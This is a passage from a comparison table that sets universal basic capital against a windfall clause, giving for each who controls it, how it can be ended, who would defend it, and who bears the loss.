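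| Universal basic capital | Owners, by selling; Congress, for future deposits | A budget law ends new deposits; taking existing shares requires compensation | Account holders, but nobody yet unborn | Each owner bears the loss |
| Windfall clause | The company and the recipient together | A change to the contract, or a refusal to pay followed by a lawsuit | The recipient's managers and lawyers | Pays nothing |
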